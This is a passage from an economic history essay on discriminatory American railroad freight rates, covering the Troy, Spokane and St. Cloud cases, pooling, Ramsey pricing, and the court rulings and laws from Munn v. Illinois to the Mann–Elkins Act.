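The case is less clear for cotton, which made up nearly a third of Troy's trade. According to the complaint, as summarized in the U.S. Supreme Court's *ICC v. Alabama Midland Railway Co*, Troy paid 47 cents per 100 pounds to the Atlantic ports and Montgomery paid 40. The Commission found a gap of 7 cents on cotton to Charleston but 2 cents to Savannah and Brunswick. The smaller gap comes to about 10 cents on a 500-pound bale. If Troy had sent all 38,500 of its 1892 bales to Savannah, it would have paid less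 than $4,000 more than at Montgomery's rate, on cotton worth $1,500,000.

The westward rate was much worse. Troy's merchants paid 23 cents to send cotton the first 52 miles, to Montgomery, and 45 cents for the remaining 320 miles to New Orleans. One witness testified that these rates kept Troy out of the New Orleans market, where buyers paid slightly more for cotton.

The railroads defended Montgomery's low rates by pointing to the Alabama River, which boats could follow to the Gulf of Mexico at Mobile. The Commission rejected this defense because the railroads had not shown that boats carried enough of this kind of freight to control the rate. The only witness the railroads' lawyer asked about cotton said the river "plays no great part". A federal appeals court later disagreed about the river, reasoning that boats carried little because the railroads had already cut their rates to keep the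 traffic.

Either explanation fits a river with few boats. The appeals court had some evidence, since Montgomery's rates had fallen a few years earlier when a boat line began to compete. But that hardly explains why Troy's wholesalers should pay more per mile than almost anyone else for the last 52 miles of the trip from Louisville.

The railroads also argued that Montgomery was a much larger city and had long been a trade centre. This argument is partly circular, because low rates attract wholesalers to a city, and railroads could then cite its wholesale trade as a reason to keep the rates low.

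### Pacific terminal rates and the Spokane case

On the Pacific coast, railroads favoured ports such as Seattle, Portland and San Francisco, and the low rates from the East to these ports were called terminal rates. An inland town often paid the terminal rate plus all or part of the local rate from the coast back to the town, even though its goods never went near the coast.

Spokane, in eastern Washington, was the most persistent opponent of this method. Every Northern Pacific and Great Northern train to Seattle passed through it. Spokane was 1,490 miles from St. Paul and Seattle was 1,829, according to the Commission's decision as printed in the Morning Oregonian's *Interstate Commerce Commission's Ruling* (1909). Ordinary class rates from St. Paul were the same to both cities, but most freight moved at lower rates for particular commodities, and these favoured Seattle. Shipping a carload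 of tin boxes and lard pails cost 85 cents per 100 pounds to Seattle and more than twice that to Spokane.

Spokane's lawyers exaggerated somewhat when they claimed that the railroads always charged Spokane the Seattle rate plus the full local rate back from Seattle. The Commission heard evidence that the railroads did this for about 14 percent of the commodities and charged both cities the same rate for another 16 percent or so. In most cases, Spokane paid the Seattle rate plus about 70 percent of the local rate.

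Spokane's merchants also had fewer places to buy from. A Seattle merchant generally paid the same freight on goods from Chicago, New York or anywhere else east of the Missouri River, so he could order from whichever factory was cheapest. A Spokane merchant usually paid more the farther east he bought. When Spokane complained, business associations from Seattle, Tacoma and Portland joined the case to protect their own advantage.

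Water competition was much better documented here than in Alabama. Sailing ships had taken 135 days or more to go around South America. From about 1900 steamers did it in 60, and in 1907 the same shipping company opened a route that crossed Mexico by rail and reached San Francisco in 25 days and Seattle in 40. Its traffic manager testified that his rates from New York were 20 to 60 percent below the all-rail rates to San Francisco, and he filed the complete cargo list of one ship, which supported his testimony. He expected to carry 250,000 tons a year.

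The Commission accepted that ships had forced the coast rates down. But it noted that for several years the transcontinental railroads had bought enough cargo space on steamers on the Panama route to control the rates there. So for a time the railroads had some control over the competition they later gave as their reason for charging Spokane more.

The Commission then examined the railroads' accounts, which a town could not do for itself. It considered what the Great Northern and Northern Pacific had cost to build, what they would cost to replace and how the companies had raised their capital. It concluded that both had been making excessive profits in recent years and ordered lower rates to Spokane. In the worked example, this would mean that the port did have ships, but the railroad was charging B more than $5.

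Spokane still grew under these rates. The Northern Pacific's receipts there more than doubled between 1903 and 1908, which Spokane's opponents cited as proof that the city was doing well. Over the same years, the railroad's receipts at Seattle nearly tripled.

### St. Cloud, where railroads competed only with other railroads

The Northern Pacific's empty cars led to the St. Cloud case. The company's line from St. Paul to Duluth was 241 miles long and ran through the milling town of St. Cloud, 76 miles from St. Paul. Three other railroads linked St. Paul and Duluth by routes of 160 to 179 miles. To fill its empty cars, the Northern Pacific decided to match their rates between the two cities but leave its St. Cloud rates unchanged.

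A St. Cloud miller at the time paid 12 cents per 100 pounds to send flour to Duluth. The Northern Pacific carried St. Paul flour through St. Cloud on the same line, but received less than 5.4 cents per 100 pounds for it as its share of a through rate to New York. The full rate to New York was 28½ cents from St. Cloud and 21½ cents from St. Paul.

The 7-cent difference came to nearly 14 cents on a standard 196-pound barrel, more than a miller could absorb when the profit on exported flour was often only 1 to 3 cents a barrel. St. Cloud's mills stayed in business by paying farmers less for wheat, usually about 6 cents a bushel below the Minneapolis price. Mills at Princeton, some 25 miles to the east, had the Minneapolis freight rate and paid the Minneapolis price, so farmers between the two towns took most of their wheat to Princeton. The Commission estimated that land around St. Cloud earned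 its owners at least $1 an acre less than similar land with better rates. Coal cost 75 to 85 cents a ton more in St. Cloud than in St. Paul.

The Northern Pacific replied that it had not caused any of this. St. Cloud had paid the same rates before, its competitors already had theirs, and in one July the company carried only 73 of the 7,223 carloads of flour that left Minneapolis for the East. The Commission found this argument strong. But it thought a railroad with so little through traffic would be a dangerous competitor if it could cut its through rate without cutting its rates to the towns in between. The cut would cost the Northern Pacific almost nothing and might bankrupt the three shorter lines. Those lines charged no intermediate town more than they charged for the full distance, but if the Commission excused the Northern Pacific, it would have to excuse them as well. Every town between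 St. Paul and Duluth might then pay more than the through rate, as St. Cloud did.

I find the Commission's answer convincing mainly because no ships were involved on this stretch.

A railroad that wins freight from ships brings the whole rail network more money towards its fixed costs. But the Northern Pacific won flour from a railroad with a shorter route, so the other company lost the revenue that the Northern Pacific gained, and the flour travelled 60 to 80 miles farther than necessary.

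St. Cloud had a second railroad, the Great Northern, and the mill that complained shipped nearly all its flour on it. At least three through routes served Spokane. Having more than one railroad evidently did not always make a town a competitive point, because the companies often agreed on what to charge.

### How pools worked and why they broke down

Fixed costs gave railroads a strong reason to form pools, which were agreements to divide the traffic, or the money from it, in fixed shares. Where two lines competed, each could gain by cutting its rate, as long as the new rate still exceeded the direct cost of carrying the traffic. But if both kept cutting, neither could pay fixed costs such as the interest on its bonds.

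Suppose three railroads between the same two cities agree to take 50, 30 and 20 percent of the revenue. In one month they earn $60,000, $25,000 and $15,000. The first railroad has earned $10,000 more than its half, so it pays $5,000 to each of the others. It has little reason to cut its rates, because it will have to hand over what it gains. Some pools divided the freight itself, and sent shipments by whichever line was behind on its share.

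Pools broke down because each member could do better by cheating. A railroad could give a shipper a secret rebate and hide the revenue, or build up its tonnage to demand a larger share when the agreement came up for renewal. New lines could cut rates until the pool let them in. American courts generally would not enforce the agreements, so a member that refused to pay what it owed could leave. Ripley points out that railroads in Britain could enforce theirs in court. Many pools had already failed by the time Congress banned pooling in 1887.

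A pool might or might not help captive towns. If city C's competition came from other railroads instead of ships, a pool might hold C's rate at $5. C's traffic would then contribute $800,000 to fixed costs, and the line could cover the rest by charging B only $3. But the line would not have to lower B's rate, and it might keep the extra money. Ripley wanted Congress to allow pools again under government supervision, partly because he thought they would make rates more stable. He also suspected that the ban on pools had encouraged the large railroad mergers in the South.

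Agreements on rates outlasted the pools, and their results differed by region. Between New York and Chicago, the railroads set each town's rate as a percentage of the New York–Chicago rate, based largely on distance. When the first-class rate to Chicago was 75 cents, a town at 72 percent paid 54 cents. Towns along the way did not pay more than the places beyond them. But this scale covered only goods that moved at class rates, and at least three-quarters of the tonnage moved at other rates. The region also had so many railroads that most shippers were within twenty miles of a second line.

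Ripley considered the Southern Railway & Steamship Association the most effective and lasting of the pools. Its members, which included both of Troy's railroads, had set rates that favoured some Southern cities over others. They gave Montgomery special low rates on cotton for export but refused them to Troy, and the Commission could not think of any valid reason for the refusal.

Railroads charged more to ship goods from New York to Chattanooga, Tennessee, than to Nashville, although the shortest all-rail route to Nashville ran through Chattanooga and on for another 151 miles. The railroads boasted in their own pamphlet that more competing systems reached Chattanooga than any other place in the South. Yet more than a decade after the ban on pooling, they still charged Chattanooga almost exactly what the association had originally fixed.

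The Louisville & Nashville Railroad, which controlled the line between Nashville and Chattanooga, argued that Nashville needed low rates to compete with cities on the Ohio River. Its lawyer told a court that the company was "vitally interested in maintaining the commercial importance of Nashville". When the Commission refused to help Chattanooga, one commissioner dissented, replying that by the railroad's reasoning Chattanooga was entitled to rates that let it compete with Nashville.

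## Whether freight rates amounted to private taxation

Merchants in Troy and Spokane complained that they paid more for freight than their competitors. Other critics of the railroads went further and said that anyone who could set such rates had the power to tax.

In April 1874 the Senate Select Committee on Transportation-Routes to the Seaboard, led by William Windom of Minnesota, reported on how to move crops to the coast more cheaply. It complained that four men, representing the four trunk lines between Chicago and New York, held powers of taxation that Congress would not venture to use, and could lower the value of property across the country whenever they liked. The economist Frank Fetter later stated the claim in general terms in *Modern Economic Problems*, writing that if the state lays down no fixed rules for rates, the private managers who set them have the power of a lawmaker.

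The argument has four premises:

1. Everyone had to ship.
2. One carrier set the charge.
3. The charge could move wealth from one place to another.
4. No voter could remove the person who set it.

Much of the evidence on whether freight rates amounted to private taxation comes from the railroads' critics. One was William Larrabee, who wrote *The Railroad Question* (1893). Before becoming governor of Iowa, he had shipped goods as a manufacturer, promoted railroads and briefly run one. As a state senator, he had introduced the bill that let townships and towns vote a 5 percent tax to help build railroads, because he expected competition between the new lines to keep rates down. By 1893 he no longer believed this and wanted the government to control railroads as thoroughly as it did the post office. Under his bill, Iowa's voters could approve or reject a tax to help build a railroad, but they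 had no such vote on the rates it later charged them.

### Whether people had to ship

Before the Civil War, many farm families produced much of what they used. Afterwards, more of them grew crops for sale and came to depend on merchants, creditors and railroads, according to Stewart's *The Economics of American Farm Unrest, 1865-1900*. They could not easily go back to older ways of moving goods because, as Larrabee observed, a new railroad drove nearly all other land transport out of its territory.

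A farmer who grew wheat for export also bore most of the freight charge. If wheat sells for $1 a bushel in New York and freight from a Kansas farm is 25 cents, the farmer gets 75 cents. If his railroad adds 5 cents, the price in New York hardly moves, because buyers there can get wheat elsewhere, so he gets 70 cents. On land that yields fifteen bushels an acre, he loses 75 cents an acre every year, and prospective buyers will offer less for the farm. A freight rate could lower the value of property in this way, as the Interstate Commerce Commission found around St. Cloud.

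The farmer will keep shipping as long as the crop brings in more than it costs him to harvest and haul. If the freight rate rises above that point, the railroad gets nothing, just as a government that taxes a trade too heavily may destroy it. Fetter thought that the need for a large and regular income usually restrained railroad officials. But he judged that their power had at times been as great as that of many political rulers. For farmers who lived by selling crops, the first premise holds about as well as it does for most taxes on trade.

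### Whether one carrier set the charge

By Fetter's count, only one station in ten was a junction, so shippers at most of the others had only one railroad. But this count understates how many shippers had a choice, because large cities had several lines. A merchant in Chicago could choose among the four trunk lines to New York.

The Windom committee concluded that competition between private railroads invariably ended in combination, so a second line would not help for long. It wanted the national or state governments to own or control at least one line, which could not join a combination, and to improve rivers and canals. Larrabee, too, had come to believe that railroads would not compete where they could combine.

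In the 1830s the New Jersey legislature promised the Camden and Amboy company protection from competition between New York and Philadelphia, so the company did not need to combine with its competitors. In return the state received 2,000 of the company's shares, 10 cents for each passenger and 15 cents for each ton of freight. This was close to tax farming, in which a ruler lets a private person collect a tax and keep part of it. According to articles that the economist Henry Carey began publishing in 1848, the company charged an average of 4.54 cents to carry a ton one mile, about 60 percent more than the average of 2.85 cents on 35 neighbouring railroads. Most railroads, however, had no such protection from the state.

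The four trunk lines did compete, and a large enough shipper could exploit their rivalry. In 1877 the Pennsylvania Railroad carried oil for Standard Oil's competitors on terms Standard Oil disliked. Standard Oil withdrew its business, the Erie and the New York Central sided with it in a rate war, and the Pennsylvania soon gave in. The next year a Standard Oil affiliate obtained a "commission" of 20 cents on every barrel of petroleum the Pennsylvania carried, whoever shipped it.

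This commission looks more like a private tax than any other charge Larrabee describes. When an independent refiner paid his freight, the railroad gave part of the money to his competitor, who had done nothing for him. But the railroad was only the collector. Its president, one of the men the Windom committee had in mind, could not hold out against his largest customer.

### What farmers paid

If railroads could tax the whole country at will, the general level of rates should reflect that burden. Average nominal freight rates fell by more than half between the late 1860s and 1900. For a long time, most historians dismissed farmers' complaints because they assumed that more productive railroads had steadily lowered farmers' shipping costs.

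But crop prices fell as well. If freight on a bushel of wheat falls from 20 cents to 12 while the price falls from $1 to 60 cents, the railroad still takes a fifth of the price. Robert Higgs therefore compared railroad rates with the prices farmers received for their output in a 1970 article. According to Stewart, Higgs found that this ratio varied a great deal between 1865 and 1900 but fell little overall, and began to move in the farmers' favour only in the 1890s.

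Mark Aldrich answered in 1980 with different data. Stanford University's *Chapter 11*, a note to a book by the historian Richard White, reports that he found relative rates fell during the 1870s, then rose through the 1880s and into the mid-1890s. Stewart describes the later trend as flat or rising. Higgs and Aldrich disagree about when relief came, but neither found much in the 1880s, when farmers were organising against the railroads.

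These ratios are still weak evidence of extraction. The ratio rises if a good harvest abroad lowers the price of wheat, even if the railroad hasn't changed its rate. It also leaves out the railroad's costs. A monopolist whose costs fall will usually cut its price too, but by less than it would under competition, so even a falling rate can include a large monopoly profit. Higgs's result does undermine the assumption that farmers must have benefited from more efficient railroads.

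Comparisons between regions are also hard to interpret. *Kansas Conflict* puts rates in New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio at about two thirds of those on the Plains, and says rates on the West Coast, in Texas and in the northern Rockies were even higher than on the Plains. A railroad through thinly settled country has less freight over which to spread its fixed costs, so it would need higher rates even if it made no excess profit.

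The protests themselves do not prove that rates were too high. Mayhew (1972), in *A Reappraisal of the Causes of Farm Protest in the United States*, pointed to considerable evidence that economic conditions were not as farmers described them. Stewart writes that most economic historians now explain the unrest by the growing risks of farming. It was strongest in states where prices, yields and incomes varied most, and where lenders foreclosed on many farms. Stewart still thinks the complaints about railroads had more merit than those about interest rates or falling prices. Railroad grievances and farming risk are compatible explanations, since a freight charge that swings from year to year relative to the price of the crop adds to the farmer's risk.

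A national average can also hide the differences that matter most to a particular town. Even if the ratio for the whole country stayed flat, Troy might have paid far more than its share while Montgomery paid less.

### A fee and a tax

In 1899 the economist Arthur Hadley wrote that a railroad's price consists of two parts, "a fee and a tax". In *A Two-Part Ramsey-Optimum Railroad Tariff*, Damus (1979) explains that the tax covers the difference between the cost of carrying one more ton and the average cost per ton, which includes the track and bridges. In the previous section's example, the captive town B paid $3 a ton in this tax and the port C paid $1.

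Economists have a theory of how to divide such a burden, and it began as a theory of taxation. In 1927 the British mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how a government could raise a fixed sum from taxes on goods while disturbing trade as little as possible. Applied to a railroad, his answer is to charge the highest mark-ups where shippers are least sensitive to price. If a higher rate barely reduces the tonnage a town ships, little trade is lost. In its simplest form, for customers whose demands do not affect one another, the rule is:

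(rate − direct cost) ÷ rate = *k* ÷ elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage by which traffic falls when the rate rises by 1 percent. The number *k* lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every customer. A regulator who wants the railroad only to cover its costs picks the lowest *k* that covers them. A monopolist free to maximize profit sets *k* at 1.

Suppose a railroad's direct cost is $2 a ton to either a captive town or a port. The elasticity of demand for shipping is 2 in the town and 5 at the port.

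| | Rate to the town | Rate to the port |
|---|---|---|
| Railroad covers its costs (*k* = 0.4) | $2.50 | $2.17 |
| Railroad maximises profit (*k* = 1) | $4.00 | $2.50 |

The town pays more than the port whether a monopolist or a regulator sets the rates, and its mark-up as a share of the rate is always two and a half times the port's. Damus therefore found little difference between the structures of the two sets of rates. Ramsey's rule can justify charging Troy more than Montgomery, but it can't justify the amount Troy actually paid, because the justified amount also depends on how much money the railroad needed.

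Damus also used the theory to explain why short hauls cost more per mile. A 1 percent rate increase adds more cents to the price of a long haul than a short one, so it discourages more long-distance traffic. A railroad that follows the rule will therefore add a flat charge per ton and charge less for mileage. In 1870 the Illinois Central's rates for first-class goods were roughly 26 cents per 100 pounds plus a quarter of a cent per mile. Fifty miles cost about 38 cents and two hundred miles about 75 cents, so the shorter trip cost twice as much per mile.

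Managers said that the flat part of the rate paid for stations. Damus doubted this, partly because managers sometimes left the charge out. In 1861 the Pennsylvania Railroad carried pig iron from Pittsburgh at a special rate with almost no flat charge. Even so, it charged $4.55 a ton to Huntingdon, 151 miles away, but only $4.25 to stations 221 to 277 miles away. Damus presumed that the lower rate was meant to win traffic from a canal beyond Huntingdon. Yet the railroad had bought that canal in 1857, so the discount may have continued after the competition ended.

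Ramsey's rule assumes that a lower rate to the port brings in freight that would otherwise not help pay for the track, so it does not justify a discount that only takes freight from another railroad, such as the Northern Pacific's discount on flour carried through St. Cloud.

The rule also counts a dollar lost in Troy and a dollar gained in Montgomery as equal, and it takes each town's trade as given, even though rates change that trade. Fetter described how rate discrimination built up some districts, depressed others, and drove industry to competitive points, where the railroad earned less. After twenty years of such rates, the port may have most of the wholesalers and be able to bargain for even lower rates.

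Such rates are also hard to sustain. Customers charged the highest mark-ups have the most reason to leave, so a new carrier can win them even if its costs are higher than the old railroad's. The old railroad then has less money to cover its fixed costs. Damus thought this conflict explained why Illinois began regulating railroads in 1871.

### What voters could do

Voters can remove the legislators who set a customs duty, even though they don't elect the collector. A railroad manager owed his job and promotion to the stockholders, as Fetter pointed out. Shippers who were not stockholders could constrain him only through a legislature or a court, so the fourth premise depends on whether those bodies were free to act.

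Charter limits, legislation and elections did little to restrain the Camden and Amboy's fares in New Jersey. Its charter limited the fare between New York and Philadelphia to $3, but the company charged $2.50 from New York to Trenton and $1.50 from there to Philadelphia. In 1842 the legislature declared the $4 fare illegal, and the company went on charging it. Opponents several times made the monopoly an election issue and lost, which Larrabee attributed to the company's lavish spending. He wrote that in California in the 1890s, similarly, the Southern Pacific was well organised but its customers were not, and that the legislature, the railroad commissioners and some judges did what the company wanted.

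Parsons thought that corruption often began with free travel. He quotes a railroad's reply to an Illinois legislator who had asked for an annual pass. The railroad reminded the legislator that he had voted against a bill in which it had an interest, and asked why it should favour him now. Members of Congress from eighteen states told Parsons that passes were a regular benefit of office. One railroad president reportedly said that he saved thousands of dollars a year by giving passes to county auditors.

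Larrabee and Parsons were campaigning for public control, and many of Parsons's informants are unnamed. Their evidence also suggests that officials had some power over the railroads. Parsons conceded that in many cases companies practically had to hand out passes, and the Pennsylvania Railroad complained that passengers riding free were crowding out paying ones. Fetter noted that railroads kept lobbyists partly because dishonest officials tried to blackmail them.

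Voters in some other states had more success in restraining the railroads. Iowans elected Larrabee, and several Midwestern legislatures had passed rate laws by 1874. Voters could not dismiss a railroad manager, but their ability to restrain one varied a good deal from state to state.

### Powerful companies that went bankrupt

Many railroads failed, which seems odd if they had the power to tax. In 1893 the Union Pacific, the Northern Pacific and the Santa Fe all went into receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run a company for the benefit of its creditors.

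In *Railroaded* (2011), a history of the transcontinental companies, Richard White argues that their promoters used public subsidies and borrowed money to build lines long before there was enough traffic to support them. Managers often ran the companies badly, and the companies often could not pay their debts. But the same people were very good at politics. They could use their friends in Congress to win favours and hold off demands for repayment, and some became rich while their companies failed.

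On White's account, a railroad could be politically powerful and badly run at the same time, so its bankruptcy is little evidence that it lacked power. A railroad could charge a captive town high rates and still go under because it had built too much track and owed too much interest. The Northern Pacific failed in 1893, and by 1909 the Interstate Commerce Commission had found that it was making excessive profits, partly at Spokane's expense.

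Directors could also divert the money before it reached the company's accounts, leaving ordinary shareholders with little of the high rates that shippers paid. Fetter describes directors who formed construction companies and awarded themselves contracts at outrageous prices. On the Camden and Amboy, the leading directors leased the railroad to their own steamboat company. Larrabee reports that, of one sum of $170,000 in freight charges, the railroad received $63,000 for carrying the goods 92 miles, a ferry company owned by the same directors received $32,000 for one mile, and the directors kept the other $75,000 under their lease.

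White's account weakens the Windom committee's picture of a few men who could do as they pleased with the nation's property, although the committee was writing about the eastern trunk lines and White writes about the West. Managers who could not forecast their own traffic were unlikely to be carrying out a plan for a whole region. But a town could lose its wholesale trade to a badly considered rate as easily as to a deliberate one.

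### A narrower power over places

On this evidence, railroads could not tax the country at will. Standard Oil could dictate to them, cities with several lines could play them off against one another while the railroads' agreements not to compete were weak, and studies of relative rates do not show a general increase in what railroads took. But where a town depended on one railroad, or on several that had agreed not to compete, managers could decide how much of the fixed costs it would bear. Within the limits set by their costs and the town's alternatives, they could help one town grow at another's expense.

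This power resembled a customs duty more than a general tax. Fetter observed that changing the rates between two places within the country has much the same effect as imposing or repealing a tariff between them. Railroads could even cancel real tariffs, a practice to which Parsons devoted a chapter. If Congress put a duty of 20 cents per 100 pounds on a foreign product, a railroad could remove the protection by carrying that product inland for 20 cents less than the American one. European governments that owned railroads sometimes did the reverse, using high freight rates in place of duties.

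The Constitution requires federal duties to be uniform throughout the United States and forbids Congress to favour the ports of one state over those of another. So Congress could not have put a duty on tin boxes bound for Spokane and exempted those bound for Seattle. Railroad managers could do much the same through freight rates, as long as Spokane had no cheaper way to get its goods and no public body set the rates.

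## How courts and legislatures took control of railroad rates

Legislatures that wanted to limit freight rates first had to establish that they could limit a private company's prices at all. The Supreme Court settled that question in a case about grain warehouses.

### Munn v. Illinois

Grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago's elevators, huge warehouses where steam machinery lifted grain out of railroad cars and later loaded it onto ships. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), nine firms controlled all fourteen elevators, and each January the firms published the storage rates they had agreed on.

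In 1871 the Illinois legislature capped the price of storing grain at 2 cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each further fifteen days. Storage firms had been charging the same amounts for the first twenty days and each further ten, so the cap cut the price of sixty days' storage from 4 cents a bushel to 3. One firm, Munn & Scott, kept its old rates and refused to take out the licence that the law required. A court fined it $100. The firm appealed, arguing that the law took its property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids.

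Chief Justice Morrison Waite, writing for seven of the nine justices, upheld the law. He relied on Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that private property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Hale gave the example of a wharf owner, who could ordinarily charge whatever he and his customers agreed, but only a reasonable rate if everyone who came to the port had to use his wharf. In 1810 English judges applied this rule to a dock company that had the only warehouses in London where importers could store certain wines before paying duty. Waite thought the Chicago elevators might be a "virtual" monopoly of the same kind, since they collected a toll on nearly all the grain passing through the city.

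The warehouse owners argued that a court, not a legislature, should decide what charge was reasonable. Waite answered that the common-law duty to charge a reasonable price was already a form of price regulation. He reasoned that nobody has a property right in a rule of common law, so a legislature could replace this one with an exact figure. For shippers, a figure set by law was much better than having to pay a rate and then sue over it. Waite admitted that legislatures might abuse the power, but he said people must "resort to the polls, not to the courts" for protection.

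Justice Stephen Field dissented, objecting that the reasoning had no limit. Waite had also written that property acquires a public interest whenever its use affects "the community at large", and Field pointed out that this covers making cloth, printing books and renting houses. Field was right about that phrase, but the ruling did not need it, because the elevators' control of the grain trade was enough to bring them under Hale's rule. Field also argued that Hale meant only property that had been dedicated to public use or carried some privilege from the government. Hale's text is less restrictive, since it mentions a wharf that has no rival simply because the port is new.

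The Court decided several railroad cases along with *Munn*, and the railroads lost those too. They had also argued that their charters were contracts letting them set their own rates. Justice Samuel Miller later explained that the Court gave its main opinion in the warehouse case because Munn & Scott had no charter, which left only the question of what a legislature could do.

Some railroads resisted rate laws. During the fight over Wisconsin's law, the president of the Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul told the governor that his directors felt "compelled to disregard" the rates it set. Still, 25 of the 38 states had railroad commissions by 1887, according to the historian Noam Maggor's *Escaping the Periphery* (2024). The Illinois commission, which became a model for others, could inspect a railroad's books, compel witnesses to testify and issue schedules of reasonable rates.

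Field's other main argument had more success later. He had argued that a price set below an owner's expenses deprives him of his property as effectively as throwing him out of the building. In 1886 the Court declared that the power to regulate was not a power to destroy. In 1890 it required states to let railroads challenge their rates in court, and in 1894 it overturned one set of rates as unreasonably low. The Court never overruled *Munn*, and in 1892 it relied on it to uphold a New York limit of five-eighths of a cent a bushel for handling grain, according to Justia, a legal website. Legislatures could still set prices, but courts could now strike down those they found too low.

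### How the Wabash case ended state control of through rates

The Wabash, St. Louis & Pacific Railway charged $39, or 15 cents per 100 pounds, to carry a carload of freight from Peoria, Illinois, to New York. On the same day it charged $65, or 25 cents per 100 pounds, for a similar load from Gilman, which was on the same line but 86 miles closer to New York.

An Illinois law treated this as evidence of unjust discrimination, which carried a fine of up to $5,000. The Illinois courts assumed that a through rate was spread evenly over every mile. On that view, the Gilman shippers had been overcharged on the 23 miles between their town and the state line, and Illinois could punish an offence within its own borders. *Munn* seemed to support the courts, since Waite had said that until Congress acted, a state could regulate its own businesses even if this indirectly affected interstate trade.

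The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1886. Miller wrote that a trip from Illinois to New York was one journey at one price. If Illinois could control its part of the price, so could every other state on the route, and a railroad would have to satisfy all of them at once. Only Congress could make rules for such a journey. Miller had joined the majority in *Munn* and accepted his share of responsibility for its language, but he said the justices had given little thought to through traffic at the time.

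One of Miller's examples is weaker than his general argument. He described a Peoria corn shipper who had to pay 25 cents because the railroad had charged someone at Gilman 25 cents, but the railroad could equally have complied by cutting Gilman's rate.

Justice Joseph Bradley dissented, joined by Justice Horace Gray and by Waite, who had written *Munn*. Bradley argued that the states had created the railroads, chosen their routes and given them the right to charge in the first place. He added that New York owned the Erie Canal, and no court had tried to control its tolls. He agreed that Congress could take over regulation of through rates whenever it wished. Because Congress had not done so, the majority's decision left those rates unregulated at first.

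States kept their power over journeys that began and ended inside their borders. Alpheus Stickney, a Minnesota railroad man whom Maggor quotes, thought legislatures could correct unfair differences in rates by lowering the local rates and leaving the companies free to raise the through rates. A railroad that earned less from captive towns would have to look for the money elsewhere. Lower local rates could not help a merchant in Gilman who shipped to New York, because he paid a through rate.

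### What the Interstate Commerce Act required

Congress had been considering railroad bills for about a decade, and after the *Wabash* decision it passed one in just over three months. John Reagan of Texas had written a House bill that banned pools and left enforcement to the courts. The Senate preferred a bill by Shelby Cullom of Illinois, which set up a commission and did not ban pools. The U.S. Congress' *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* combined Reagan's ban with Cullom's commission. Its main rules were these:

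| Subject | What railroads had to do | What the Act left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable rates | Charge reasonable and just rates | Who would set a new rate if the old one was too high |
| Discrimination between persons | Charge everyone the same for a like service, at the same time and in similar circumstances | Which circumstances were similar |
| Undue preference | Give no unreasonable advantage to any person, company, place or type of traffic | How large an advantage was unreasonable |
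| Long and short hauls | Charge no more in total for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it, in similar circumstances | Whether competition at the farther point made the circumstances different |
| Pooling | Stop dividing freight or earnings with competing railroads | Whether railroads could still agree on rates alone |
| Publication | Print their rates, keep to them and give ten days' notice of increases | How to detect a secret rebate |

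The Act did not apply to traffic wholly within one state. A five-member Interstate Commerce Commission heard complaints and could order a railroad to stop violating the Act. But if the railroad ignored the order, the Commission had to ask a federal court to enforce it. The court could hear new evidence, so a railroad had little reason to present its full case to the Commission.

The rule on long and short hauls was meant for towns like Gilman and Troy, but it applied only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Five months after the Act became law, the federal circuit court in Oregon held in *Ex parte Koehler* that competition at a place could justify a lower rate there than at a nearer place. In a California case, San Bernardino paid higher rates than Los Angeles, although it was 60 miles closer to the East on one of the competing railroads. District Judge Ross dismissed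 the Commission's petition because ships and other railroads competed for the freight to Los Angeles.

Read this way, the exception covered most of the cases Congress had written the rule to address, because railroads seldom charged more for a shorter trip unless they had competition at the farther end. The Commission therefore tried to narrow the exception. It accepted that water competition could make circumstances different, but it wanted railroads to ask permission first if their only excuse was competition from other railroads.

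### The two decisions of 1897

In May 1897, in what became known as the Maximum Freight Rate case, the Supreme Court held that the Interstate Commerce Commission had no power to set maximum railroad rates. The Commission had found that railroads charged too much from Cincinnati and Chicago to several southern cities, and had ordered them to charge no more than certain lower rates. The Court reasoned that judges could decide whether a past rate was reasonable, but that setting future rates was a legislative power. Congress could delegate that power to a commission only by saying so plainly, and it had not done so in the Act of 1887.

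In the earlier example, the captive town B paid $5 a ton. Suppose the Commission found that rate unreasonable and thought $4.50 fair. It could condemn the $5 rate but not order the railroad to charge $4.50. The railroad could drop its rate to $4.95, and B's merchants would have to file a new complaint.

In November the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Troy. It said that it was "no longer an open question" whether competition between rival routes counted under the rules on undue preference and on long and short hauls. It did count, and a railroad could act on it without asking the Commission first. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, complained that the Court's decisions had gone far towards making the Commission useless.

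Either decision alone would have left the Commission a way to help towns like Troy. If the Court had only accepted competition as an excuse for charging Troy more than Montgomery, the Commission could still have set a reasonable maximum rate for Troy. It could still have ordered railroads to stop charging more for the shorter trip if the Court had only denied it the power to set rates. After both decisions in 1897, the Commission could do little for a captive town except publicise its complaint and help it in court.

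### How Congress restored the Commission's powers

Congress responded in three steps, starting with the Elkins Act of 1903. The Act made any departure from a published rate an offence and allowed courts to fine shippers who took rebates as well as railroads that gave them. The big railroads supported it because it helped them refuse rebates to large shippers.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the Commission the rate-setting power that the Court had ruled it lacked. After a complaint and a hearing, the Commission could set a maximum rate, and its order took effect unless a court suspended it. A railroad that objected now had to go to court itself, and disobeying the order could cost it $5,000 a day. The Act also let the Commission prescribe how railroads kept their accounts, which gave it better evidence on whether a rate was justified.

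The Mann–Elkins Act of 1910 removed the phrase about similar circumstances from the rule on long and short hauls. A railroad could still charge a nearer town more than a farther one, but only with the Commission's permission. The Commission could also suspend a rate increase while it investigated, and the railroad had to show that the increase was reasonable.

By 1910, a public body, the Interstate Commerce Commission, could review and change the rates that had hurt towns such as Spokane. Railroads still proposed most rates, and the Commission could not examine every one. But a manager who wanted to charge a captive town more than a port now had to justify the difference to officials who could reject the higher rate.

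### Shreveport and the favouritism of states

Public control did not always make rates fair between places, because the public body might represent only one of them. Texas's railroad commission set low rates for journeys within the state. Sending wagons 148 miles from Dallas to Marshall, in east Texas, cost 36.8 cents per 100 pounds, while sending them just 42 miles to Marshall from Shreveport, Louisiana, cost 56 cents. Similarly, Houston's merchants paid 50 cents to ship first-class goods 118 miles to Lufkin, while Shreveport's merchants paid 69 cents to ship the same class 112 miles.

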